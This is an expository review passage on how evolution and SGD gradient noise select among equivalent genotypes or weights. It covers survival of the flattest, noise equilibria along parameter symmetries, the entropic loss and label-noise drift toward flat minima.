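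As the population gathered at the fittest integers, the average mutation rate fell. Stephens and colleagues attribute this to strings with low rates having fitter offspring. Another process may contribute if the rate also applies to the bits that encode it. Strings with low rates then seldom mutate to other rates, so low rates build up even without selection.

A change in the fitness values helps separate these explanations. Once 60% of the population had reached the best integers, the researchers made a different, isolated integer the best. The average mutation rate rose, the population reached the new optimum, and the rate fell again. A population with fixed rates of 0.01 for mutation and 0.8 for crossover did not reach it. The persistence of low rates cannot explain the temporary rise. Strings with high rates were more likely to reach fitter integers, and their rates then spread with those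 integers.

The crossover rate also depended on the state of the population. In one simulation, the two best strings were 000000 and 111111, and mixtures of the two were very unfit. The average crossover rate dropped sharply at first, then recovered as the population settled around one of the two. Among equally fit genotypes, success therefore depended on the fitness of their likely offspring, which changed as the population evolved.

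### Genotypes that encode small neural networks

In *Emergence of Algorithmic Language in Genetic Systems*, Angeles Palacios, Waelbroeck and Stephens evolved instructions for building neural networks. Each chromosome had eight blocks, the first of which listed up to four blocks to use. The listed blocks determined which of 12 inputs connected to which of four hidden neurons. The remaining blocks had no effect, so chromosomes that differed only in those blocks produced the same network.

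Fitness measured how quickly a network learned, through ordinary gradient-based training on noisy examples, to average its first three inputs. A network needed connections to all three inputs to succeed. The population had 220 chromosomes and evolved for 1,000 generations. In each generation, a quarter of the offspring received a mutation.

Early in the run, some chromosomes took the necessary connections from block b and others from block d. The chromosomes that used b usually had the same connections in block d, although d had no effect on their networks. If mutation or crossover switched the first block from b to d, the offspring could still learn the task. By generation 1,000, 53% of the sampled chromosomes had an identical first block, and 97% shared two of its four genes.

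The unused block is stronger evidence because selection for fast learning acts directly on the blocks in use. But an unused block can look well prepared just because an ancestor used it, and in a population of 220, chance and shared ancestry make chromosomes alike. Stephens later wrote that certain genotypes were "consistently preferred" in this model. If independent runs reached the same preference, chance would be unlikely to explain it.

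Angeles Palacios and colleagues also evolved chromosomes with one bit per connection, which left essentially no equivalent genotypes. After 1,000 generations, these chromosomes were less uniform than the block-based ones. Their average fitness was higher until about generation 250 and slightly lower afterwards. This fits the idea that the block-based population had evolved toward genotypes whose offspring worked. However, the two encodings also differ in how easily random changes produce a working network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having equivalent genotypes.

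### Survival of the flattest

Robustness can also outweigh a difference in fitness. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain this with two strains, A and B. Suppose A replicates 1.5 times as fast, but only 10% of its mutations are harmless, compared with 20% of B's, and the rest are lethal. If half of all offspring mutate, 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's survive, so A still grows faster. If every offspring mutates, only 10% of A's and 20% of B's survive, so B grows faster despite replicating more slowly. B gains the advantage when more than about 91% of offspring mutate.

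This effect is called survival of the flattest, because the robust strain sits on a lower but flatter peak of the fitness landscape. Wilke and Adami describe a test with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for limited resources. Forty strains evolved for 1,000 generations in two environments that differed only in mutation rate. The researchers then chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in replication speed and let the members of each pair compete.

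Without mutations, the strain from the low-mutation environment replicated at least 50% faster than its competitor in every pair, and more than ten times faster in two. In all 12 pairs, it won at low mutation rates and lost at high ones. The researchers measured each strain's robustness by how slowly its average fitness fell as the mutation rate rose, and these measurements predicted the mutation rate at which the winner changed. They picked the pairs with the largest speed differences, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be but doesn't measure how common it is.

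The experimenters controlled fitness, but the cause of the programs' robustness is less clear. Wilke and Adami report that digital organisms become more robust even when their genome length is fixed, so robustness does not require extra non-functional code. The organisms seem to evolve more fault-tolerant code, which is often slower, but Wilke and Adami say they do not understand well what makes a genome robust.

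A slower strain that wins in this way must first grow from a single mutant. In simulations of replicating RNA, Wilke found that such a mutant had a chance of taking over whenever its descendants would eventually become the better competitors. The mutant's own replication speed mattered little.

Flatter populations do not always win at high mutation rates. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports competitions between simulated quasispecies, clouds of closely related mutants. Although the steep and flat quasispecies had similar overall replication rates, the steep ones won every pairing except one, in which the mutation rate was very close to the steep quasispecies' error threshold. Beyond that threshold, a population can no longer maintain its fittest sequences.

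### Proteins in large and small populations

*Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (Bloom, Lu and colleagues, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment that closely parallels the RNA simulation. The researchers evolved the enzyme cytochrome P450 from a single starting gene. Each generation, they introduced an average of 1.4 mutations per gene copy and kept the variants with at least 75% of the starting enzyme's total activity.

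Only the population size differed. One population had 435 variants per generation and evolved for 15 generations. Another 22 populations each had a single sequence and evolved for 25 generations. In these, the researchers tested one mutant at a time and kept the old sequence if the mutant failed. This procedure is the same as the blind-ant walk, except that some mutants carried several mutations.

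To measure robustness, Bloom and colleagues made 435 new mutants from the large population and 435 from the pooled single-sequence populations. In the last generation, 50% of the mutants from the large population still passed the activity test, compared with 39% from the single-sequence populations. Since 48% of the starting gene's mutants had passed, most of the gap came from a loss of robustness in the single-sequence populations. The starting gene was probably already robust, because it came from a population of 174 variants that had evolved for 16 generations. From these and other measurements, Bloom and colleagues estimate that a single mutation preserves function 35% of the time on average over the neutral network, and 51% in a very large population.

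Proteins from the large population also withstood heat and urea better. This fits the theory, because a stable protein can absorb more destabilizing mutations before it stops working. But direct selection for stability, the main rival explanation, could also explain this result. The test measured total activity, which depends on how much working enzyme the cells contain, and proteins from the large population did reach higher levels in the cells.

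Both kinds of population faced the same test, so any direct benefit of stability would have existed in both. This makes a direct benefit a less likely cause of the difference, but does not exclude it. If measurements vary at random, a variant with activity well above the threshold passes more reliably than one near it. Competition in the large population could build up this small advantage over several generations, whereas a single-sequence population has no competition.

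Recombination is another possible cause, because copying a mixture of genes can join parts of different genes, and only the large population contained a mixture. Bloom and colleagues limited the number of copying cycles to reduce recombination, and found no significant sign of it in 22 of the final sequences. They also ran only one large population, although its robustness stayed between 45% and 52% throughout.

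Whether the same process matters in nature depends on population size times mutation rate. Bloom and colleagues cite estimates of 10 to 100 for a typical bacterial protein, a range that gave only part of the full effect in the RNA simulation. They expect much higher values for many viruses, but think the product is probably too small for the process to matter in humans and other multicellular organisms.

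### Viruses and viroids

RNA viruses have high mutation rates and large populations, but early tests of survival of the flattest in these viruses were hard to interpret. Wilke and Adami discuss a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, that became dominant when it started at a tenth of the population but not when it started at a thousandth. Robustness could explain this, but so could chance or a fitness that depends on how common the strain is.

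*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) reports a more direct test with the same virus. The researchers took two populations with different histories, A and B, and let each adapt to the same cell culture for about 100 generations. The populations' genomes differed at 54 positions. Population A outcompeted B under normal conditions. When the researchers added the mutation-causing drug 5-fluorouracil, B competed better as the dose increased, and it outcompeted A at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen had a similar effect.

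The researchers assessed robustness in three ways. Among 1,000 clones from each population, fitness varied much less in B than in A. B also had about twice as many mutations in the two stretches of genome they sequenced. In the third test, they repeatedly restarted each of 24 lines per virus from a single plaque, the patch of dead cells produced by one virus and its descendants. Selection is weaker in such small populations, so harmful mutations accumulate. After about 25 generations, A had lost more fitness than B. A harmful mutation reduced fitness by an estimated average of 44% in A and 6% in B, while the estimated rates of harmful mutation did not differ significantly.

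A drug that causes mutations can also affect viruses in other ways. B might have been better at keeping the drug out of its genome, or at growing in cells the drug had damaged. Sequencing after treatment showed that B still had more mutations than A, although A's number had risen by a larger factor. The repeated-restart test is better evidence of robustness because it did not involve the drug, but it does not show why B was more robust. The two viruses already differed when the experiment began, so the experiment tested the consequences of robustness, not its evolution.

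Sanjuán and colleagues also cite an experiment with viroids, small RNA molecules that infect plants and encode no proteins. Under ultraviolet radiation, which causes mutations, a slow but genetically diverse viroid improved relative to a faster, less diverse one. This result is compatible with survival of the flattest, but genetic diversity is only an indirect sign of robustness.

Direct selection for stability may also explain mutational robustness in viroids. Elena, Gómez and Daròs (2009) suggest in *Evolutionary Constraints to Viroid Evolution* that viroids must fold into compact structures to escape RNA silencing, a defence that destroys foreign RNA. If a compact fold also tolerates mutations well, robustness may be a side effect of selection for that protection.

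### Proteins and viruses from patients

Capel, Parera and Martinez (2014), in *Epistasis as a Determinant of the HIV-1 Protease's Robustness to Mutation*, found no sign that a natural HIV enzyme was more robust to mutation than a version made by random mutation in the laboratory. The natural enzyme, a protease, came from an infected person, and the two versions worked about equally well. Of 82 single mutants of the natural enzyme, 46% had lost all activity, compared with 48% of 60 single mutants of the laboratory version. The average loss of activity did not differ significantly either.

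This is weak evidence against the evolution of robustness. The laboratory version differed from the natural one by only four amino acids, so it may have inherited most of its robustness from the natural one. The samples were also so small that a gap of 11 percentage points, as in the P450 experiment, would be only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily go undetected. Capel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one laboratory version.

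The experiment did show that a mutation's effect depends strongly on the rest of the protein. Of 23 mutations tested in both versions, 12 had clearly different effects. One was lethal in the natural enzyme and harmless in the laboratory version, while another showed the reverse. Two proteins can therefore have similar overall robustness but tolerate different mutations.

More recent work looks in patients for flat viral populations, in which many variants have similar frequencies and none dominates. *Association of Liver Damage and Quasispecies Maturity in Chronic HCV Patients* reports that hepatitis C virus populations become more diverse during long infections until they reach this state, and suggests that most viral populations eventually do the same. *In-Host Flat-like Quasispecies* also finds such populations in patients, and notes that even about 500,000 sequence reads per stretch of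 genome may not capture all their variants.

Flatness here describes the frequencies of variants, whereas in the digital-organism experiment it described how little mutations reduce fitness. A population could have many equally common variants because the infection has lasted a long time, or because the immune system attacks whichever variant becomes common. To show robustness, researchers would have to mutate the variants and measure how well the mutants grow.

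## Theory of gradient noise along exact parameter symmetries

SGD moves one parameter setting at a time, like a very small population, so any preference among equivalent weights has to come from the steps rather than from competition. The two-weight model f(x) = u·w·x is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of each step exactly.

### One step in the two-weight model

Let g be the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product uw. By the chain rule, the slope is wg for u and ug for w, so an SGD step with learning rate η changes u to u − ηwg and w to w − ηug. The difference of the squares is then

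(u − ηwg)² − (w − ηug)² = (1 − η²g²)(u² − w²)

The terms proportional to η cancel because both squares contain −2ηuwg. Each step therefore multiplies the imbalance u² − w² by exactly 1 − η²g², whatever the sign of g. Two steps with opposite values of g leave the product uw almost unchanged, but both reduce the size of the imbalance as long as η²g² is below 2.

If u and w are the axes of a plot, all settings with the same imbalance lie on a hyperbola, and the gradient always points along it. Because the step is straight and the curve bends, the step ends slightly off the curve, on the side with the smaller imbalance.

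For example, suppose that x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, that the target y is x plus label noise of variance 1, and that the loss is (uwx − y)². The average loss is lowest when uw = 1. At that point g is the label noise times 2 or −2, so g² averages about 4. With a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per batch, each step reduces the imbalance by about 0.04% on average. If the weights start at (2, 1/2), the imbalance is 3.75 and takes roughly 1,700 steps to halve. The product stays close to 1 meanwhile, so the weights move toward (1, 1). If the noise averages out over the full dataset, full-batch gradient descent has g = 0 at (2, 1/2) and stays there.

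In SGD, the same g moves both weights, but u moves by wg and w by ug, so the smaller weight receives the larger random steps. Random steps increase a weight's square on average, so the smaller weight's square grows more and the imbalance shrinks. Adding independent random numbers of equal variance to u and w would instead leave the average imbalance unchanged, while individual runs drifted ever further in either direction. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) draw this contrast between SGD and ordinary diffusion in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Gradient noise is therefore more like a mutation bias, which can favour a genotype even in a small population, than like the competition that favours robustness in a large one.

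### Quantities that noise-free training conserves

The reduction per step is proportional to η². Halving the learning rate therefore quarters the reduction per step but doubles the number of steps needed to travel the same distance, so the total reduction roughly halves. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps without noise, does not change the imbalance. Starting from (2, 1/4), it reaches uw = 1 with the imbalance still at 3.94, whereas from equal positive weights it ends at (1, 1). The final function is the same in both cases, but the final weights depend on the starting weights.

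Other continuous symmetries have conserved quantities for the same reason. The loss does not change along a symmetry, so the gradient has no component in the direction the symmetry moves the weights. In the two-weight model this direction is (u, −w), which is the direction in which u² − w² increases fastest. Gradient flow never moves along it, so u² − w² stays fixed. For a ReLU neuron, the conserved quantity is the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. For weights that feed into a normalization layer, it is their squared length. For two adjacent linear layers, it is the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, which Zhao and colleagues include in their catalogue of conserved quantities.

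Not every continuous symmetry has its own conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar give the example of a network of two linear layers with 2 × 2 weight matrices, which has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. The fourth symmetry rotates the activity of the two hidden neurons. It adds no conserved quantity because the direction in which it moves the weights is not the direction of steepest increase of any function.

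### The law of balance

The imbalance result extends to any loss with a rescaling symmetry between two groups of weights, u and w. Let N(u) be the total variance of the single-example gradients for the weights in u, and N(w) the same for w. In the continuous-time approximation of SGD, Ziyin, Li and Ueda prove a "law of balance", which amounts to

rate of change of (‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) = (η/B) × (N(u) − N(w))

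where B is the batch size and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared weights in u. The group with more noise grows relative to the other. Enlarging u and shrinking w by the same factor reduces the noise in u and increases the noise in w, because each group's gradient is proportional to the size of the other group. The drift therefore corrects itself and, as long as both groups receive noise, there is exactly one rescaling at which it stops.

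The equation has no random term, even though the steps are random, because the gradient of every batch, not only the average gradient, is perpendicular to the symmetry direction. Noise therefore never pushes the weights directly along that direction, and only the systematic second-order effect remains. When u and w are single numbers, the imbalance decays exponentially at a rate of η/B times the variance of g, which agrees with the exact calculation above.

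A balance point at a finite distance requires noise in both groups. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer ReLU network, this condition holds for every neuron that is active on some inputs, if the label noise is independent of the input and varies in every output direction. A neuron that is inactive on all inputs has no gradient, so its weights do not change.

### Balanced noise without balanced weights

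Balanced noise coincides with balanced weights in the two-weight model, but not in general. Suppose a linear hidden neuron has 100 incoming weights, listed in the vector w, and one outgoing weight u. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and the label noise also has variance 1. If the network already computes the best function and the loss is squared error, the gradient noise has variance 4‖w‖² in u and 4u² in each incoming weight, for a total of 400u² across the incoming weights. The noise therefore balances when ‖w‖² is 100 times u².

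Ziyin and colleagues, in their work on noise equilibria, solve the general two-layer linear network and find that the balance between incoming and outgoing weights depends on how much the inputs and the label noise vary in each direction. Suppose such a network must copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, and the label noise has variance 1 on the first output and 0.01 on the second. One balanced solution uses a separate hidden neuron for each input. The first neuron has an incoming weight of 1.19 and an outgoing weight of 0.84, while the second has 0.38 and 2.67. With equal noise on both outputs, all four weights would be 1.

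This example also bears on the common claim that SGD prefers flat minima. If the loss is half the squared error and sharpness is the sum of its second derivatives, the solution with all four weights equal to 1 has a sharpness of 8, the lowest possible for this function. The noise-balanced solution has a sharpness of 18.7. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) derives the sharpness for linear networks of any depth. In this model, SGD selects the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction, and it can select an arbitrarily sharp one if the noise is uneven enough. Gradient noise depends on the inputs, the weights and the label noise, but sharpness depends only on the inputs and the weights, so reducing one does not always reduce the other.

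Incoming and outgoing weights can also have different amounts of gradient noise at equilibrium. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, consider neurons that raise their summed input to a power d instead of applying a ReLU. Multiplying the incoming weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged if the outgoing weights are divided by cᵈ. At equilibrium, the average squared gradient of the incoming weights is d times that of the outgoing ones. For a ReLU the factor is 1, so the two are equal.

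### The noise equilibrium theorem

The most general result of this kind covers exponential symmetries, Ziyin and colleagues' term for symmetries in which a small transformation adds a small multiple of Aθ to the weight vector θ, where A is a symmetric matrix. For the rescaling of a ReLU neuron, A is diagonal, with an entry of 1 for each incoming weight, −1 for each outgoing weight and 0 for other weights. For the scale symmetry of normalization layers, A is the identity matrix on the affected weights. Gradient flow conserves C = θᵀAθ, while an SGD step with batch gradient G changes it by exactly η²GᵀAG. In the two-weight model, this change equals −η²g²(u² − w²), as before.

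Gradient noise makes the weights drift along the symmetry toward settings with less total noise. In the two-weight example, the settings (c, 1/c) all compute the same function, but the noise is 4/c² in u and 4c² in w, for a total of 17 at c = 2 and 8 at c = 1. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives a general version of this relation, in which C decreases if total noise increases with C along the symmetry, and increases if total noise decreases with C.

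This relation explains why the equilibrium is unique. Moving a distance λ along the symmetry multiplies the noise in each eigenvector direction of A by e^(−2λμ), where μ is the eigenvalue. The noise terms fall exponentially with λ where μ is positive and rise exponentially where it is negative, so their sum has a single minimum. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, for every starting setting, the drift is zero at exactly one point along the symmetry, unless it is zero everywhere along it. They also prove that C always moves toward its value at that point.

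Under the theorem, the equilibrium can lie at infinity. With the scale symmetry, all the relevant eigenvalues are positive, so noise keeps falling as the weights grow. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step perpendicular to the weights adds exactly η²‖G‖² to their squared length. Gradients shrink in inverse proportion to the length of the weights, so the growth slows but doesn't stop. If the noise otherwise stays the same, the length eventually grows with the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling the length takes 16 times as many steps.

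Weight decay, which adds a penalty γ‖θ‖² to the loss, makes this equilibrium finite. It reduces C by about 4ηγC per step, and growth and decay cancel at a length proportional to the fourth root of η/γ. For rescaling symmetries, weight decay pulls the incoming and outgoing weights toward equal squared lengths. Where noise alone would make the lengths unequal, as in the neuron with 100 inputs, the weights settle between those lengths and equal ones.

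In the two-weight model, noise and weight decay both reduce the imbalance between the weights. Full-batch gradient descent with weight decay γ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01 shrinks the imbalance by about 0.04% per step, as fast as the label noise did, and lowers the best product from 1 to 0.99. Balanced weights at the end of training are therefore evidence of gradient noise only if weight decay is absent or would produce a different balance than noise.

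Along a single symmetry, the equilibrium is independent of the starting weights, as Ziyin and colleagues say, but those weights can still determine which function training reaches and which of several discrete, equivalent solutions it ends at. In the two-weight example, (−1, −1) is as balanced as (1, 1), and the starting signs influence which one SGD approaches. The equilibrium also moves while the rest of the network is learning, and proving convergence then requires extra assumptions, including that the noise does not fade away and that the equilibrium moves in a simple, random-walk-like way.

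### Learning rate, batch size and time

Near a minimum, averaging over a batch of B independent examples divides the variance of g by B. The imbalance in the two-weight example therefore shrinks by a fraction 4η²/B per step. Doubling the learning rate cuts the halving time from about 1,700 steps to about 430, while raising the batch size from 1 to 10 increases it to about 17,000. If the learning rate and the batch size both increase tenfold, the halving time falls to about 170 steps, but the number of examples used stays at about 1,700.

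The loss falls much faster. At (2, 1/2), a step with a learning rate of 0.01 removes about 8.5% of the error in the product uw, so the error halves in about eight steps. In such a case, training first finds a good function, and then the weights drift slowly among equivalent values. But Ziyin and colleagues expect that if the ratio of learning rate to batch size is high enough, the weights will get close to equilibrium early and stay there while the loss is still falling.

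Even very weak noise leads to the same equilibrium if training lasts long enough, and this equilibrium can be far from where gradient flow ends. Over a fixed training time, SGD approaches gradient flow as the learning rate goes to zero. Ziyin and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether the learning rate goes to zero first or the training time goes to infinity first, so treating SGD as gradient flow plus a small correction fails in the long run. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 100, however, the imbalance in the example would take about 17 million steps to halve, so most of it could remain when an actual training run stops.

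### Finite steps and randomness

The factor 1 − η²g² contains the whole batch gradient, not only its random part, so full-batch gradient descent with a finite step size also reduces the imbalance. Ziyin and colleagues extend the equilibrium theorem to full-batch gradient descent and to discrete SGD, where it applies to the average change per step. Among the training procedures they compare, the theorem excludes only gradient flow. They conclude that one could regard the finite step size as the essential cause, but find that SGD reaches these equilibria much more easily in practice.

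In the two-weight model, if the targets have no noise (y = x), every example has the same gradient, so SGD and full-batch gradient descent take identical steps. Starting from (2, 1/4) with a learning rate of 0.01, they reduce the imbalance by only about 0.06% before uw reaches 1 and g vanishes. Label noise keeps g² at an average of about 4 indefinitely, so the imbalance keeps shrinking.

Larger networks also stop drifting once they fit the data perfectly, because every batch gradient is then zero under the usual losses. If the noise fades as training approaches a perfect fit, the weights can move toward the equilibrium without reaching it. The theorem is therefore most relevant when the data has label noise that the network cannot memorize, or when training injects fresh noise.

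Full-batch gradient descent can also keep moving if its learning rate η is large, because it becomes unstable at a minimum whose sharpness (the largest second derivative in any direction) exceeds 2/η. During training, sharpness often rises to this threshold, known as the edge of stability, and the weights then oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) uses a smoothed version of the path to calculate how these oscillations change the conserved quantities. In the two-weight model, the oscillations shrink the imbalance without any randomness.

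However, the shrinking stops once the minimum is stable. For the loss ½(uw − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.5, the stability threshold is a sharpness of 4. Where uw = 1, the sharpness is u² + w². At (2, 1/2) it is 4.25, so full-batch gradient descent started nearby oscillates. Once the imbalance has fallen from 3.75 to about 3.46, the sharpness is 4 and the oscillations can die out. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis find that the imbalance generally freezes at a nonzero value, whereas persistent label noise would continue to reduce it. A change in a conserved quantity is therefore not by itself evidence of randomness, especially at large learning rates.

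### The entropic loss

The same effect appears as an extra term in the loss. A gradient step uses the slope at its starting point throughout, whereas gradient flow follows the slope as it changes. Over the same interval, gradient flow on a batch loss ℓ ends at

θ − η∇ℓ + ½η²(∇²ℓ)∇ℓ

plus smaller terms, where ∇ℓ is the gradient and ∇²ℓ is the matrix of second derivatives. The actual step ends at θ − η∇ℓ. To make gradient flow reproduce the step, the loss needs an additional term whose gradient is ½η(∇²ℓ)∇ℓ. That term is (η/4)‖∇ℓ‖². Averaging over batches gives the entropic loss:

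training loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the batch gradients

The name comes from an analogy with entropic forces in physics, which arise from random fluctuations rather than differences in energy. In the two-weight example, the extra term is η(u² + w²) when uw = 1. It equals 0.0425 at (2, 1/2) and 0.02 at (1, 1), while the training loss is 1 at both. Gradient descent on this term reduces the imbalance by 4η² per step, the same rate as in the exact calculation.

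When the learning rate is very small, the extra term is so weak that less noise can offset only a small increase in training loss. Xu and colleagues show that, in this limit, the minimum of the entropic loss is the minimum of the training loss with the smallest average squared batch gradient. For full-batch gradient descent, the extra term is zero at every minimum, so it favours none of them. The entropic loss is an approximation for small learning rates that describes the average push on the weights but not their random fluctuations. Because SGD keeps fluctuating, it may not reach the minimum of the entropic loss, so a theorem about that minimum gives only a prediction of where SGD ends up.

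### Which symmetries survive

*Neural Thermodynamics* proves two theorems about which symmetries of the training loss are also symmetries of the entropic loss. If the entropic loss keeps a continuous symmetry over a range of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, that symmetry must preserve the total squared length of the weights. Rescaling a neuron and scaling normalized weights generally change this length, so the entropic loss does not keep these symmetries. It does keep every orthogonal symmetry, meaning one that preserves all lengths and angles, such as permutations of neurons, sign flips and rotations.

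The length of the gradient explains the difference. Rescaling (1, 1) to (2, 1/2) changes the gradient from (−1, −1) to (−1/2, −2), and its squared length rises from 2 to 4.25. Exchanging u and w then turns the gradient into (−2, −1/2), which has the same squared length, so the entropic loss is equal at (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2). Because the entropic loss keeps the permutation symmetry, the ordering of the neurons still depends on spontaneous symmetry breaking.

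Gradient noise also leaves the rotation symmetry of a linear hidden layer unbroken, although this symmetry is continuous. In Nguyen and Montúfar's example with 2 × 2 matrices, noise and weight decay do not affect the rotation symmetry, which also has no conserved quantity. A noise equilibrium of linear layers is therefore unique only up to a rotation of the hidden activity.

The first theorem needs a qualification, because noise alone does not break every continuous symmetry that changes the length of the weights. Many classifiers convert a list of scores into probabilities that stay the same when a constant is added to every score. If each score has its own additive constant, or bias, then adding the same constant to every bias is an exact symmetry that changes the length of the weights. But this shift does not change the gradient, so the noise is the same everywhere along it. The gradient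 components for these biases always add up to zero, so SGD without weight decay keeps the sum of the biases constant, and only weight decay selects a particular setting. This is consistent with the theorem's proof, where the condition on the length of the weights comes from the weight-decay term.

Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, derive that under noise and finite steps alone, a continuous symmetry survives to first order only if it leaves the length of the update unchanged. Rotations and shifts always do, but rescaling generally does not. The result extends beyond gradient descent to any update rule U whose matrix of derivatives is symmetric, as it is for the gradient of any loss, and the extra term is then (η/4)‖U‖².

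Ziyin, Ren and colleagues also connect this term to irreversibility, meaning that a step forward followed by a step backward does not return to the starting point. In the two-weight example, suppose g = 2 at (2, 1/2) for one training example. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights to (1.99, 0.46). A step back, using the gradient recomputed there, moves them to about (1.9984, 0.4964), where the imbalance is 3.747 instead of 3.75. They prove that this mismatch, the discretization error and two further measures of irreversibility from physics all give the same extra term at small learning rates.

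The result covers Adam, a widely used method that adapts the learning rate of each weight, only when Adam's effective update satisfies the condition on U. In general, the correction for a finite step need not be the gradient of any function, and there may then be no entropic loss to minimize. Ziyin and colleagues note that unequal learning rates break orthogonal symmetries such as rotations, because they scale the components of the gradient differently. But Adam sets each weight's rate from that weight's gradients, so exchanging two neurons together with their rates still changes nothing.

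### Why separately trained networks might share representations

The entropic loss also underlies an argument about similarities between networks. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, large models learn increasingly similar internal representations even if they differ in architecture and data. The similarity observed so far is fairly weak. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, construct a model in which the similarity becomes perfect. They define two hidden layers as perfectly aligned if the inner product of the activities for every pair of inputs is the same in both layers, up to a single constant factor. The layers then differ only by a rotation and a scale.

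The model has two networks, each a stack of trainable linear layers between two frozen, invertible linear transformations that stand for the rest of a larger network. The networks may differ in width, depth and frozen parts. They receive different invertible transformations of the same inputs, as a simple model of images and their captions. The targets are a linear function of the original inputs plus label noise. All trainable layers must be wide enough to represent the linear function.

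Fitting the data determines only the product of the trainable matrices. The symmetry between neighbouring linear layers can distort the hidden activity, so almost all perfect solutions are misaligned with one another. These distortions also change the gradients. At the minimum of the average squared gradient, the noise in neighbouring layers balances in every direction of the hidden activity. Together with the fixed product, this condition determines the hidden representation up to rotation and scale. The frozen transformations and the choice of input view cancel out. In deeper networks, the middle layers only rotate and rescale the activity, so every hidden layer of one network aligns with every hidden layer of the other.

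In the earlier task of copying two inputs, the balanced weights give the first input ten times as much influence as the second on the inner product between hidden activities. A second network with different frozen layers would reach the same ratio. Under noise-free gradient flow, each network's ratio would depend on its starting weights. Other explanations of shared representations, such as a common preference for simple functions, cannot explain this alignment, because all the solutions compute the same function.

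The theorem requires both networks to have the same targets and label noise. If the noise variances on the two outputs were swapped for the second network, its ratio would be 1 to 10, and the two networks would compute the same function with clearly different representations. Separately collected image and text data could easily differ in this way, and the mechanism would then make the networks less alike.

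The label noise must also be independent of the input, and Ziyin and Chuang note that alignment fails if the remaining errors depend on the input. This condition is hard to meet in classification, because some images are more ambiguous than others. Noise must be present in every output direction. If the network can fit all the targets exactly, every solution that does so has zero gradient noise, and the entropic loss does not favour the aligned ones.

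Weight decay, which most large networks train with, can also prevent universal alignment. Ziyin and colleagues prove that with vanishingly small weight decay and no entropic term, the selected solution is no longer universally aligned. Weight decay balances the weights rather than the gradient noise, and balanced weights still depend on the frozen layers and on the view of the inputs. When weight decay and the entropic term are both present, their relative strength determines how much alignment remains.

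The restriction to linear networks is harder to assess. Ziyin and colleagues argue that nonlinear networks with small weights behave approximately like linear ones, but the theorem does not guarantee that the weights stay small. Stacking linear layers does not enlarge the set of functions that a sufficiently wide network can compute, so the middle layers of a linear network need only rotate and rescale their inputs. In a nonlinear network, successive layers can compute different features, and perfect alignment between all the layers would mostly prevent this.

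The theorem also concerns the minimum of the entropic loss as the learning rate approaches zero. In this limit, the batch size does not affect which solution has the least noise, as long as some gradient noise remains. But the time to reach that solution is proportional to the batch size divided by the square of the learning rate. A smaller learning rate therefore lengthens the training needed for the networks to align, though it makes the entropic loss a better approximation of the average effect of a step.

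## Theory of when gradient noise changes the function learned

The noise equilibria and the alignment theorem concern weights that compute the same function. Noise can also change the function, either while the weights approach the zero-loss set or by moving them along it afterwards. A network with four inputs shows how much can depend on this. It computes

f(x) = u₁w₁x₁ + u₂w₂x₂ + u₃w₃x₃ + u₄w₄x₄

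so each input has a coefficient that is a product of two weights. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and every target is 1. The network fits all three examples whenever its coefficients are (1 − s, s, s, −s) for some number s. On the new input (1, −1, −1, 1) it then returns 1 − 4s. The sparse solution, s = 0, returns 1, while the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, s = 1/4, returns 0.

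### Drift along the zero-loss set

Label noise keeps SGD moving even after a network fits the original targets perfectly. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) analyses training that adds fresh random noise to the targets at every step. Near any weights that fit the original targets, such training behaves as if the loss had an extra term, which sums over the training examples the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The result holds for any width, depth and activation function.

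The extra term is easiest to derive if the zero-loss set is pictured as the floor of a valley. Let the loss be ½hn², where n is the distance from the floor and the curvature h varies along the valley. With squared-error loss, h is also the squared length of the output gradient, so label noise of variance σ² moves the weights across the valley in random steps of variance η²σ²h, where η is the learning rate. The loss pulls them back by a fraction ηh of their distance per step. The two effects balance when n² averages about ησ²/2. This average doesn't depend on h because the variance of the random steps and the strength of the pull are both proportional to h.

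Away from the floor, the loss also slopes along the valley, with slope ½h′n², where h′ is the rate at which h changes in that direction. This slope has the same sign on both sides of the floor, so the random steps do not average it out. The weights therefore drift by about η²σ²h′/4 per SGD step toward the part of the valley with less curvature. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides this drift by B.

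Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove a version for general networks. Starting near a good fit, SGD with label noise comes close to a point where the slope of a regularized loss nearly vanishes. For small learning rates, this loss is

training loss + (ησ²/4B) × sharpness

where sharpness is the sum of the second derivatives. On the zero-loss set, the formula coincides with the entropic loss, because label noise makes the average squared batch gradient proportional to the sharpness. The same term therefore acts on both kinds of choice, among weights with the same function and among functions with the same fit.

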